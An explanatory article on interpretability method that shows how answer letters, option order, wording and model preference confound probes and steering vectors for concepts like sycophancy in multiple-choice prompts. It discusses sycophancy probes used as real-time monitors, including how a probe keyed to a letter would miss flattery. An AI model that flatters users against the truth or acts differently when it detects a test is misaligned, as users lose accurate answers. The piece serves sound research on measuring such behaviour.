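# Separating a concept from the chosen answer in the internal states of language models

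## What a forced-choice question asks a model to represent

Researchers often want to know whether a language model internally represents some property of its behaviour, such as whether it is flattering the user or stating a falsehood. A common method is to give the model multiple-choice questions, record the numbers inside it as it processes each answer, and look for a pattern that distinguishes answers with the property from answers without it. But the two answers also differ in their labels, positions and wording, and one of them is probably the answer the model would choose. The pattern may reflect any of these differences, so the experiment has to be designed to separate the property from the others.

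A forced-choice question is a prompt that lists fixed options and asks the model to pick one, usually by a letter or by Yes or No. The format lets researchers measure a vague behaviour as a number, so *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses it for personality traits. It is still a normal way to measure sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, computes the probability of the sycophantic option in A/B questions. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) chose the format for *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* because it allows two prompts to differ only in a single token at the end.

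### One question, two options

Sycophancy, in the sense that Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give it, means siding with a user over the truth. Their dataset includes questions in which a user states a claim and the model must agree or disagree with it. Nina Panickssery's post *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* suggests a flat-Earth believer for cases where the facts are settled. Put together, the two give a simple example:

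> I think that the Earth is flat. Do you agree or disagree with this claim?
> (A) Agree
> (B) Disagree
> Answer:

The two options differ in five respects.

- The concept label. Agreeing is sycophantic here and disagreeing is not. This is the researcher's judgement about the option, and nothing printed in the prompt states it.
- The answer identifier, meaning the symbol that stands for the option. It could as well be 1 and 2, or X and Y.
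- The displayed row, meaning the option's place in the printed list. A researcher could print the line for B above the line for A.
- The wording. One option affirms and the other negates.
- The model's preference. Before anyone supplies an answer, the model already gives one option a higher probability than the other.

The assignment of identifiers to option contents is the answer key. In the example the key is A for Agree and B for Disagree.

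### Tokens, logits and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters such as the letter A. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds something to it. This updated vector is the residual stream, and the values researchers record from it are activations. The models discussed here work from left to right, so the vector at one position depends only on that token and the tokens before it.

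After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. These scores are logits. Exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities. If only the two letters count, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are their logits, then

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}},\qquad z_A-z_B=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If the logit of A is 2 higher than the logit of B, A is about 7.4 times as likely as B, or 88% against 12%. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader quantity, the answer mass, which is the total probability of all continuations that give the same answer. In a lettered question, one token commits the model to an option, so the letter's probability serves as the answer mass.

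The search for concepts in activations rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a feature of its input as a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to adjusting sliders along many such directions. To find a direction, researchers take pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept and subtract one input's vector from the other's. In the standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". This method depends on the inputs in each pair differing in only one way, but options A and B above differ in five.

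Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The weak form does not imply that sycophancy is one of them. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The definition matters because "sycophancy" covers both agreeing that the Earth is flat and endorsing a user's political outlook, and only the question about the Earth has a correct answer.

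Two tools make use of a concept direction, the direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products, so that the weights themselves form a direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one of the probes that Wu and Wei train has 3,584 weights and reads one token at one layer. A steering vector works the other way: the researcher adds it to the activations during a run in order to change what the model does,

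$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. A positive $\alpha$ should bring out more of the concept and a negative one less, as *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) sets out the convention. The researcher's labels decide what a probe or a vector is called, and the name settles nothing about its effect. Alex Turner, who worked on early sycophancy vectors, attached that caveat to a "corrigibility vector" (corrigibility is willingness to accept correction): the label does not mean that the vector induces the behaviour the researchers had in mind.

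### Supplied answers and chosen answers

The letter after "Answer:" is a chosen answer if the model picks it or gives it the highest probability, and a supplied answer if the researcher writes it into the prompt, whatever the model would have said. Researchers usually build steering vectors from supplied answers. For example, contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, runs the same question once with A at the end and once with B. Turner describes this as conditioning the model on each choice and contrasting its internal states.

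Researchers supply the answer because a well-trained model may almost never agree that the Earth is flat, which would leave them with nothing to compare. But the activations then come from a model reading a sycophantic answer that it might not have given itself. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this difference is smaller than it looks, because a chat model tends to go on and justify whichever letter it has been given. If so, the activations at the letter should partly reflect the sycophantic behaviour, but it is unclear how much of the signal comes from the behaviour and how much from the letter itself.

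The extraction position, the token at which the researcher records activations, matters for the same reason. If two prompts differ only in the final letter, their vectors are identical at every earlier position because the model processes text from left to right. A vector from the token just before the answer contains no supplied letter, but by then the model has processed the options and assigns more probability to one of them. A vector from before the options cannot reflect the answer key, which the model has not yet processed.

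### The four cases

The flat-Earth question has four cases, one for each combination of key and answer. The last column applies to a model that rejects the claim under either key.

| Answer key | Answer identifier | Displayed row | Wording | Concept label | Would the model have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (A = Agree, B = Disagree) | A | top | Agree | sycophantic | no |
| Original (A = Agree, B = Disagree) | B | bottom | Disagree | not sycophantic | yes |
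| Swapped (A = Disagree, B = Agree) | A | top | Disagree | not sycophantic | yes |
| Swapped (A = Disagree, B = Agree) | B | bottom | Agree | sycophantic | no |

Under the original key alone, the letter, the row, the word, the concept label and whether the model would have picked that answer all determine one another, so no analysis of those two cases can distinguish a direction for sycophancy from a direction for the letter A.

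Swapping the key in half the prompts breaks the link between concept and letter. If sycophantic counts as +1 and non-sycophantic as −1, and A counts as +1 and B as −1, then the product of the two numbers is +1 in both cases under the original key and −1 in both under the swapped key. The product averages zero over all four cases, so the letter no longer predicts the concept. Arranging prompts so that the concept falls equally often under each identifier and in each row is called counterbalancing. The post on sycophancy datasets recommends a simple form of this, randomising the letter that carries the user's view.

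Using both keys also lets researchers pair the cases differently. Panickssery and colleagues compare A with B under one key. For a baseline, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares A under one key with A under the other, so both prompts end in the same letter but the options above it are swapped.

Some links remain after the swap. The letter A is still in the top row in all four cases, "Agree" is always the sycophantic word, and the sycophantic answer is always the one the model would not have given.

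The link between letter and row is easy to break by printing the line for B first. Wording is harder to separate from the concept, because a concept has to be expressed in some words. One remedy is to ask whether the user is mistaken, so that the sycophantic answer becomes "No". Another is to change the claim. If the user says that the Earth is round, "Agree" is still the affirmative word but is no longer sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls this genuine agreement and gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and a model that also answers 6. Answering "Disagree" to the claim about the Earth would be an error but not sycophantic either, so a direction for sycophancy should give both options a low score.

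Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows why the true claim is needed. Suppose steering makes a model agree less often with false claims. The steering direction may have isolated deference to the user. It may instead capture the polarity of Yes and No and push towards disagreement everywhere, or capture agreement in general, with some kinds of agreement easier to reduce than others. All three explanations predict less agreement with false claims, so a test using only those claims cannot distinguish them. A test that includes claims on both sides, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round, can tell them apart.

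Wu and Wei instead keep the assistant's reply, such as "(A)", identical within each pair and change only the value in the user's claim, from a true one to a false one. The letter, its row, and the word "Agree" therefore cannot reveal the label. But because the assistant always agrees, the label now matches whether the user's claim is false, so a probe that detected false claims and had no information about agreement could score just as well.

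The model's preference is the hardest of the five to control, because the researcher cannot set it in the prompt and has to measure it. Yu and colleagues say that label and probability mass align when the option with the concept is the more likely one, and conflict when it is less likely. For a model that rejects the flat Earth under both keys, all four cases are conflicts, so a direction for "sycophantic" cannot be distinguished from one for "not what the model would have said". Separating the two requires questions on which the same model leans towards agreeing. But a model may agree with a false claim out of ignorance, so Wu and Wei keep only facts that a small model judges correctly when no user has voiced an opinion. Sycophancy in the strict sense is the difference between what a model judges true and what it answers under pressure from a user, which are measured separately.

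### What would count as separation

A direction represents the concept rather than the answer if the activation along it stays the same when the identifier, the row, the wording or the model's preference changes and the concept stays fixed. The activation must also change when the concept changes and the other four stay fixed. Without this second requirement, a direction that responded to nothing would pass.

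A direction can score sycophantic answers above honest ones with the same letter and still depend mostly on the letter. Suppose the letter contributes three times as much as the concept, so that the score is $s = c + 3i$, where $c$ is +1 for a sycophantic answer and −1 for an honest one, and $i$ is +1 for A and −1 for B. Under the original key, the sycophantic answer is A and scores 4, while the honest answer scores −4, so the direction appears to separate them perfectly. Under the swapped key, the sycophantic answer is B and scores −2, while the honest answer scores 2. The concept still affects the score, but any single cut-off low enough to include every sycophantic answer also includes the honest A. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and a test has to report how much the score depends on each variable.

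Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) name three possible outcomes of steering in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Suppose a researcher extracts a vector under the original key, where the sycophantic option, Agree, is A, and applies it unchanged under the swapped key, where Agree is B. If the vector raises B, it shows semantic-label following. If it raises A, it shows extraction-index following, which means it favours the identifier that the target option had when the researcher built the vector. With X and Y in place of A and B, such a vector would favour X. A vector that favours whichever option is in the top row shows extraction-row following, which the researcher can detect only by reordering the rows independently of the letters. All three outcomes are identical under the original key, so a gain measured there does not distinguish them.

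### A monitor that reads the letter

Wu and Wei describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time that adds little computation, because probes read activations the model computes anyway. They note that each new model needs a new probe. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions for training a probe and accidentally puts the sycophantic option under B in every one. It trains the probe on 800 questions and tests it on the other 200. A probe that has learned only to recognise the letter B gets all 200 right, because the held-out questions also have the sycophantic option under B. If the team swaps the options in half of the test questions, the score drops to 100, the same as guessing. If it swaps them in all 200, the score drops to zero.

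In practice, the monitor would rarely be used on lettered questions. If a chatbot replied "Yes, that's right" to a false claim, there would be no B for the probe to detect, while a correct answer of B in a school quiz might trigger it. A steering vector with the same flaw could also do harm, because subtracting it to make a model more honest would push the model towards A, whatever A said.

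## How a model picks an answer letter, and where position bias enters

To answer the flat-Earth question with a letter, a model has to choose an option and then find the letter beside it. A model can be better at choosing the option than at finding its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. When they scored the option letters, the 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right, about the same as guessing. When they scored the option texts instead, it got 32%. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% with letters and 65% with texts.

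In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found when in training Olmo 7B, an open model, learns to answer with option letters. They used questions that contain their own answers. For example, they told the model that corn is yellow and then asked what colour corn is. Accuracy on these questions rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while the model was still poor at harder benchmarks. An activation near the answer may therefore reflect the choice of an option, the search for its letter, or both, depending on the layer and the token.

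### From the options to a letter

Most of the work happens in attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at position $m$ with the key at every position $n$ up to that point, and the better the match, the more of the value $v_n$ it copies:

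$$o_m=\sum_{n\le m}a_{m,n}v_n,\qquad a_{m,n}=\frac{\exp(q_m^\top k_n/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le m}\exp(q_m^\top k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If one weight $a_{m,n}$ is close to 1, the head in effect copies a single position's value to position $m$.

Lieberum and colleagues worked backwards from the output of the largest Chinchilla model to study how it picks a letter. They calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct letter. The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs (the other main part of a layer, which processes each position separately), and 45 of these components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of those 45 components with their outputs on another question, a technique called activation patching. The model mostly gave the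 letter that was correct for the other question.

They describe the route to the letter roughly as follows.

1. Some heads attend from the last token to the text of the correct option and bring information about it to the last position.
2. Later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct-letter heads, turn this information into a query that means something like "the Nth item in the list".
3. The vectors at the printed letters supply the matching keys, and the heads attend to the letter of the Nth item.
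4. The heads copy the identity of that letter to the last position, and its logit rises.

The researchers found that the heads producing the answer attend to the letters, not the option texts. Because the model reads from left to right, the vector at the letter B cannot contain information about the text of option B, which comes after it. The heads can match a letter to its text by their shared position in the list. In this circuit, queries and keys mainly carry information about position, and values mainly carry information about the letter. The researchers did not study how the model determines which text is correct.

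These heads' code for "second item" is partly a code for the letter B. On ordinary questions, a three-dimensional version of their queries and keys worked as well as the full version. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, it recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured as loss. With digits, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

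Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar sequence in smaller open models. They took two versions of a question, one with the correct option at A and one with it at B, and copied the last token's activation vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the vector from layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. The researchers also converted the vectors at each layer into logits, as the model does after its last layer. The chosen letter gained most of its lead later, at layers 26 and 29.

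When Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the symbols from letters to digits and left the correct option in its row, the decisive layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's row and layer 29 the symbol found there. If they are right, an activation difference from the last token would be confounded mainly with the row at layer 24 and with the symbol at layer 29. With the unusual symbols Q, Z, R and X, Olmo gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, before it switched to the printed symbols at layer 29.

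Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, extended the search to 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They looked at the end-of-line token after each option. Unlike the letter, this token comes after the option's text, so its vector can summarise the whole line. For a given head, they score option $i$ by

$$S(d_i)=q_N^\top k_{t_i},$$

where $q_N$ is the query at the last token of the prompt and $k_{t_i}$ is the key at the end of option $i$'s line. They compute the score before the model adds information about token positions. In every model, some heads in the middle layers gave the correct option the highest score often enough to match or beat the model's own answers on most benchmarks. Setting the outputs of all such heads to zero in Llama 3.1 8B brought its accuracy down to almost chance.

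These heads, which Tulchinskii and colleagues call select-and-copy heads, work with different label symbols. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) later supported this finding in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images. Four of the model's heads were among the ten that focused most sharply on one label symbol, whichever set of symbols the prompt used, but how sharply they focused varied with the set.

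### Where a preference for a letter can enter

Several parts of this mechanism could favour an option regardless of its content. In Chinchilla, some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, and most of the 13 MLPs among the 45 components boost one or two letters much more than the others. Qwen 2.5 1.5B tends to favour A at layer 20, before the answer has settled. Wiegreffe and colleagues think this may be because the token A is common in text.

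Tulchinskii and colleagues offer some evidence that later layers add to the model's sensitivity to the order of the options. They shuffled the options and counted the questions answered correctly both before and after. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.2% of questions correctly at first and 22.5% both times. Answers read from its best attention head were correct for 64.0% at first and 54.3% both times. About 85% of the head's correct answers stayed correct after the shuffle, compared with 57% of the model's, so much of the sensitivity to order seems to arise after that head.

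That does not hold for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Its best head's score on the same benchmark fell from 72.5% to 36.3% when the options were shuffled, so half of its correct answers depended on the order. The comparison also somewhat favours the heads, because the researchers picked the best one using questions with known answers and could pick a different one after the shuffle.

### Telling identifier bias from row bias

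Identifier bias is a preference for a symbol, such as the token A, regardless of where it appears or which option it labels. Row bias is a preference for a position in the list, such as the top, regardless of the symbol there. An ordinary prompt always puts A at the top, so a model that picks A too often could have either bias.

To separate them, a researcher has to move the contents, letters and rows independently. Suppose a model's preference for A over B is the sum of three preferences: $c$ for "Disagree" over "Agree", $b$ for the symbol A over B, and $r$ for the top row over the bottom. Let $c=1$, $b=0.5$ and $r=1$. The flat-Earth question has four possible layouts.

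| Top row | Bottom row | $z_A-z_B$ | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agree | B. Disagree | $-c+b+r$ | 0.5 | A, Agree |
| A. Disagree | B. Agree | $c+b+r$ | 2.5 | A, Disagree |
| B. Disagree | A. Agree | $-c+b-r$ | −1.5 | B, Disagree |
| B. Agree | A. Disagree | $c+b-r$ | 0.5 | A, Disagree |

The model prefers "Disagree", yet in the usual layout it answers "Agree". The average of all four values, 0.5, is the identifier bias. The average is 1.5 with A on top and −0.5 with A at the bottom, and half the difference, 1, is the row bias. A researcher who swaps only the contents and always prints A first sees only the two layouts with A on top. Their average, 1.5, is the sum of the two biases, and the researcher can't tell from those two layouts how much each bias contributes.

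Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured these effects in 20 models and called them token bias and position bias. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full benchmark, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

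To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues either shuffled the letters relative to the rows or removed the letters and had the model choose among the texts. For each letter, they calculated recall, the share of questions with that correct letter that the model got right, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Shuffling should have averaged out row bias, but the imbalance hardly changed, so identifier bias was the main cause in this model.

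Row bias mattered more in some other models. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced imbalance without letters. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the two biases had been partly cancelling each other. Removing letters also changes the task, since the model no longer has to find a symbol. The remaining imbalance is therefore only an approximate measure of row bias in the original format.

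Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to treat the options fairly did not reduce the bias (6.1 points), and asking it to reason first reduced it a little (4.5 points). These figures are for models from 2023, and Zheng and colleagues found that even models from the same family did not consistently favour the same letter, so the bias has to be measured again for a newer model.

### The PriDe correction

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to correct the answers, called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It treats the probability that a model gives to a letter as the product of a prior preference for the letter and a belief about the content beside it. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th identifier, $q$ the question and $x^I$ the list with its contents in order $I$, then

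$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i\mid q,x^I)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i\mid q)\,P_{\text{deb}}(o_{f_I(i)}\mid q,x),$$

where $o_{f_I(i)}$ is the content beside $d_i$ in that order, $x$ is the list in its default order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula assumes that neither the prior nor the belief depends on the order.

Now rotate the contents through the identifiers until each content has stood beside each identifier once. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and averaging over the rotations gives every identifier the same total from the contents. Only the prior still differs between identifiers:

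$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i\mid q)=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal I}\log P_{\text{obs}}(d_i\mid q,x^I)\right),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of rotations and softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities. Rotating a four-option question takes four runs of the model. PriDe saves most of this cost by estimating the prior on a small sample, for example 5% of the questions, and averaging it. For every other question it divides the observed probabilities by this average and rescales:

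$$\tilde P_{\text{deb}}(o_i\mid q,x)\propto \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(d_i\mid q,x)}{\tilde P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}.$$

In the flat-Earth example, the two layouts with A on top give an average log-odds of 1.5 for A, which is a prior of about 82%. In the usual layout, the model gives A ("Agree") 62%. Dividing by the prior lowers this to 27%, so the answer changes to "Disagree". The correction doesn't require known answers. Because the prior contains both biases, they don't have to be separated either.

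Across the 20 models, PriDe reduced the imbalance more than permuting the options did with similarly little compute, and it usually raised accuracy a little. A prior estimated on one subject mostly worked on others, though accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different. Tulchinskii and colleagues later found that PriDe's benefit was unstable across models and datasets. PriDe changes only the output probabilities, so any preference for a letter in the model's activations remains and can affect a concept direction taken from them. A steering vector can also be tied to a particular identifier, as in the extraction-index following that Gao and colleagues describe.

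### Answer positions in questions the model writes

In a more recent study of a related task, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write four-option questions and mark the correct answer, which left its position up to the model. On questions about school subjects, all ten spread the answers unevenly. The Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek favoured B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro favoured B and C. Almost every model put too few answers at D.

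When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first row. The letters therefore seem to weaken a preference for the first row here, although they were the main source of imbalance when GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions. Telling the models to balance the answers nearly removed the bias in DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on reading-comprehension questions, but smaller models still did not balance them as well.

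Tang and colleagues then recorded activations from the question, before the model had written any options. They trained a small neural network on these activations to predict where the correct answer would go. In every model they probed, it did better than guessing and better than always naming the most common position. In most models, the prediction was best near the end of the question. So when a model writes its own options, its activations can already contain a tendency towards one position before it writes them.

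However, the probe may have detected the question's subject rather than a plan. With the ordinary prompt, Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers across positions very unevenly in history (1.29) and fairly evenly in biology (0.21), on a scale where 0 is even and 1.73 means every answer is in the same position. The probe used questions written under the balancing instruction. If similar differences between subjects persisted under that instruction, a probe that recognised only the subject could still beat both baselines.

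To test whether these states affect the answer's position, Tang and colleagues built a mean-difference vector,

$$v_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{|H_B|}\sum_{h\in H_B}h-\frac{1}{|H_A|}\sum_{h\in H_A}h,$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the activations from questions whose answers ended up at A and at B. They added it to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 200 questions whose answer the model had originally put at A. The best result came from layer 13, at the second-to-last token of the question: at the highest strength in their comparison with random vectors, 22.2% of the answers moved to B. Random vectors of the same length moved about 8–10%, so the direction itself accounts for perhaps 12 to 14 percentage points.

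Some of these changes were what the researchers wanted. In one case, a question about the study of organisms and their environment stayed the same, and "Ecology" moved from the first option to the second. In another, the vector also moved the correct answer to B, but it did so by changing the question from the world's largest desert to the largest continent, with Asia as the answer. A mean difference between two answer positions can thus affect content, just as a vector built for a concept can affect the letter.

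### The same patient with and without letters

The circuit studies suggest that the model uses the last token before the answer to produce a letter. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined how much information about the subject matter remains at that token. They gave 60 descriptions of patients to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Each model had to recommend one of four levels of care, from staying at home (A) to going to the emergency department (D). Each description appeared in two prompts with identical clinical text. One prompt ended with instructions and lettered options, and the other let the model answer in its own words.

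The effect of answer letters varied by model. For patients described in everyday language, Gemma 4B got 55.0% right with letters and 71.7% without, while Gemma 12B got 81.7% right with letters and 71.7% without. Qwen scored 6.7 points higher with letters, but 60 cases are too few to rule out chance. In earlier work on an emergency asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did much worse when they had to give a letter, while two Claude models did not.

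A fixed preference for one letter does not explain the loss in Gemma 4B. A model with a fixed preference for B would have kept choosing B when the researchers reassigned the letters in all 23 other possible ways. All three models instead tended to keep the same recommendation (about 64% of the time in Gemma 4B, 80% in Gemma 12B and 83% in Qwen), while the letter repeated no more often than chance. Reassigning the letters still raised Gemma 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost to its level without letters. Under the original assignment, it had often chosen B, a doctor's visit within weeks, for patients who needed one within two days. Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the original assignment combining with a preference for particular recommendations. Testing only that assignment would have made the model look worse at triage than it was.

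To see what the models represented, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation vector into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. In each model they picked three features that respond to medical text and rarely to other text. These features peaked within the patient's description in at least 98% of cases. None of them was active at the last token before the letter in any of the 60 cases, in any model. In the two Gemma models, features that peak on the added instructions and options supplied more than 91% of the direct contributions to the letters' logits, ignoring sign.

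These features distinguish medical text from other text, but the question is about urgency, so the model may still represent the relevant concept when they are inactive. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to tell emergencies from other cases. The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

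| Model | Patient's description, with letters | Last token before the answer, with letters | Last token before the answer, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

In both Gemma models, information that separates emergencies from other cases is still readable at the last token. A second method supports this for Gemma 12B. A network that describes activations in words mentioned medical content at that token in all 60 cases, though as a secondary subject behind the question format. In Qwen, the probe found nothing at that token, but its inputs were the features of an autoencoder that fails to reproduce about a third of Qwen's activation, so the information could be in the missing part. The signal is about as weak in free text as with letters, which suggests that the letters do not weaken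 it.

Even the Gemma result has the same confound as the flat-Earth example under a single key. In the lettered prompts, D always stood for the emergency department, so the probe could be detecting that the model is about to say D rather than urgency. Free text has no answer letter, but there the probe could be detecting the recommendation the model is about to make. Running the probe on the 23 shuffled versions would help separate urgency from the letter, though not from the recommendation.

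The concept can be present earlier in the prompt even though its features are missing at the last token. The probes read urgency almost perfectly from the patient's description, and by the time the model chooses a letter, the heads may only need information about which item to copy. The options come after the description, so the description has the same activations with and without letters. The near-identical probe scores for the two prompts (they differ by at most 0.009) therefore don't show whether letters change how the model interprets the case. Being able to read a signal also doesn't show that the model uses it to choose. When the researchers removed or steered along the features most associated with the lettered format in Gemma 4B, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed.

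## What an activation difference keeps and what it cancels

Subtracting a model's internal state on one prompt from its state on a similar prompt cancels anything that affects both states equally and leaves everything that differs between the prompts, including the concept.

### Contrastive activation addition

In contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, the two prompts differ only in the answer letter supplied at the end. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example for short-sightedness, a choice between 100 dollars in a week (option A) and 10 dollars right now (option B). The positive prompt ends in "(B", the short-sighted answer, and the negative prompt ends in "(A".

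The researcher runs both prompts, records the residual stream at the letter in one layer, and subtracts the second state from the first. Averaging over a dataset $D$ gives the steering vector

$$v_L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left[h_L(x_i,y_i^+)-h_L(x_i,y_i^-)\right],$$

where $h_L$ is the state at layer $L$, $x_i$ is the question, $y_i^+$ is the letter of the option with the concept and $y_i^-$ is the other letter. At this position the model has just read the letter and is about to predict the next token, usually the closing bracket. Turner gives the reason for recording there: the model should be ready to explain the choice.

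Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions for each behaviour and added the vector at every position after the prompt. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, the vector had the largest effect around layer 13. The effect depended on the behaviour. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 45%. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 63% to 56%, but adding it also lowered the average, to 60%.

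Taking the mean difference is still a standard way to build a steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it and lists the main alternatives. An older method, activation addition, uses a single pair of prompts. Another works on the outputs of individual attention heads. A third applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences to find the direction along which they vary most.

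The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the vector doesn't depend on which positive prompt goes with which negative one, as Braun points out. Close pairing helps because it puts the same questions in both sets. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines the mean difference without any pairing, using one set of prompts that expresses the concept and one that does not. If the sets also differ in topic or length, the vector includes those differences too.

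Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer option cancels the other variables and isolates the behaviour. Their argument works for the topic and wording of the question, which are identical in both prompts. But the answer letter differs within every pair, so its effect can cancel only on average across pairs, if the answer expressing the concept is A as often as B.

### Pairs that differ before the answer

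A researcher can also leave out the answer and change the text before it. For example, the researcher could tell the model to please the user in one prompt and to be truthful in the other, ask the flat-Earth question in both, and record the state just before the answer. Gao and colleagues build their vectors from prompts that stop at this point.

These prompts don't supply a letter, but they can still confound the concept with one. If A stands for "Agree" in both prompts, a model that follows the instructions is about to answer A in the first and B in the second, so the concept coincides with the upcoming letter in every pair. Changing the scenario has the same problem. A truthful model is about to answer B if the user claims that the Earth is flat and A if the user claims it is round, so a direction for "the user is wrong" would also be a direction for an upcoming B. Also using pairs in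 which A stands for "Disagree" removes the link with the letter, but "the user is wrong" still coincides with an upcoming "Disagree".

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares contexts that look like a test with contexts that look like real use. It records the state at the closing bracket after the letter of the selected option. That state can reflect both the context and the letter, so the letters have to be balanced across the two contexts.

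### What remains after averaging

A simple model shows how much of each confound remains in contrastive activation addition. It is an illustration, not a measured law. Suppose that the state at the supplied letter is a sum of four vectors,

$$h=g+s\,a+t\,c+p\,r,$$

where $g$ is the effect of the question, $a$ the effect of the letter, $c$ the effect of the concept and $r$ the effect of the model's preference. Each sign is +1 or −1. The sign $s$ is +1 for A and −1 for B, $t$ is +1 for the option with the concept, and $p$ is +1 if the supplied answer is the one the model would have chosen.

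Within a pair, the other three terms flip sign, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels $g$ and doubles them. If the concept is under A and the model prefers that option, the difference is $2c+2a+2r$. Moving the concept to B changes the sign of the letter term. If the model prefers the option without the concept, the sign of the preference term changes.

Now let $q$ be the share of questions with the concept under A. A share $q$ of the differences contains $+2a$ and a share $1-q$ contains $-2a$, which average to $2(2q-1)a$. Let $\rho$ be the average of $t\cdot p$, which is 1 if the model always prefers the option with the concept and −1 if it never does. The mean difference is then

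$$v=2c+2(2q-1)a+2\rho r.$$

The table applies this to five sets of questions.

| Questions | $q$ | $\rho$ | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth, original key only; model rejects the claim | 1 | −1 | $2c+2a-2r$ |
| Flat Earth, both keys; model rejects the claim | 0.5 | −1 | $2c-2r$ |
| Concept under A in 55%; preferences balanced | 0.55 | 0 | $2c+0.2a$ |
| Letters balanced; model prefers the concept in 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 | $2c+1.2r$ |
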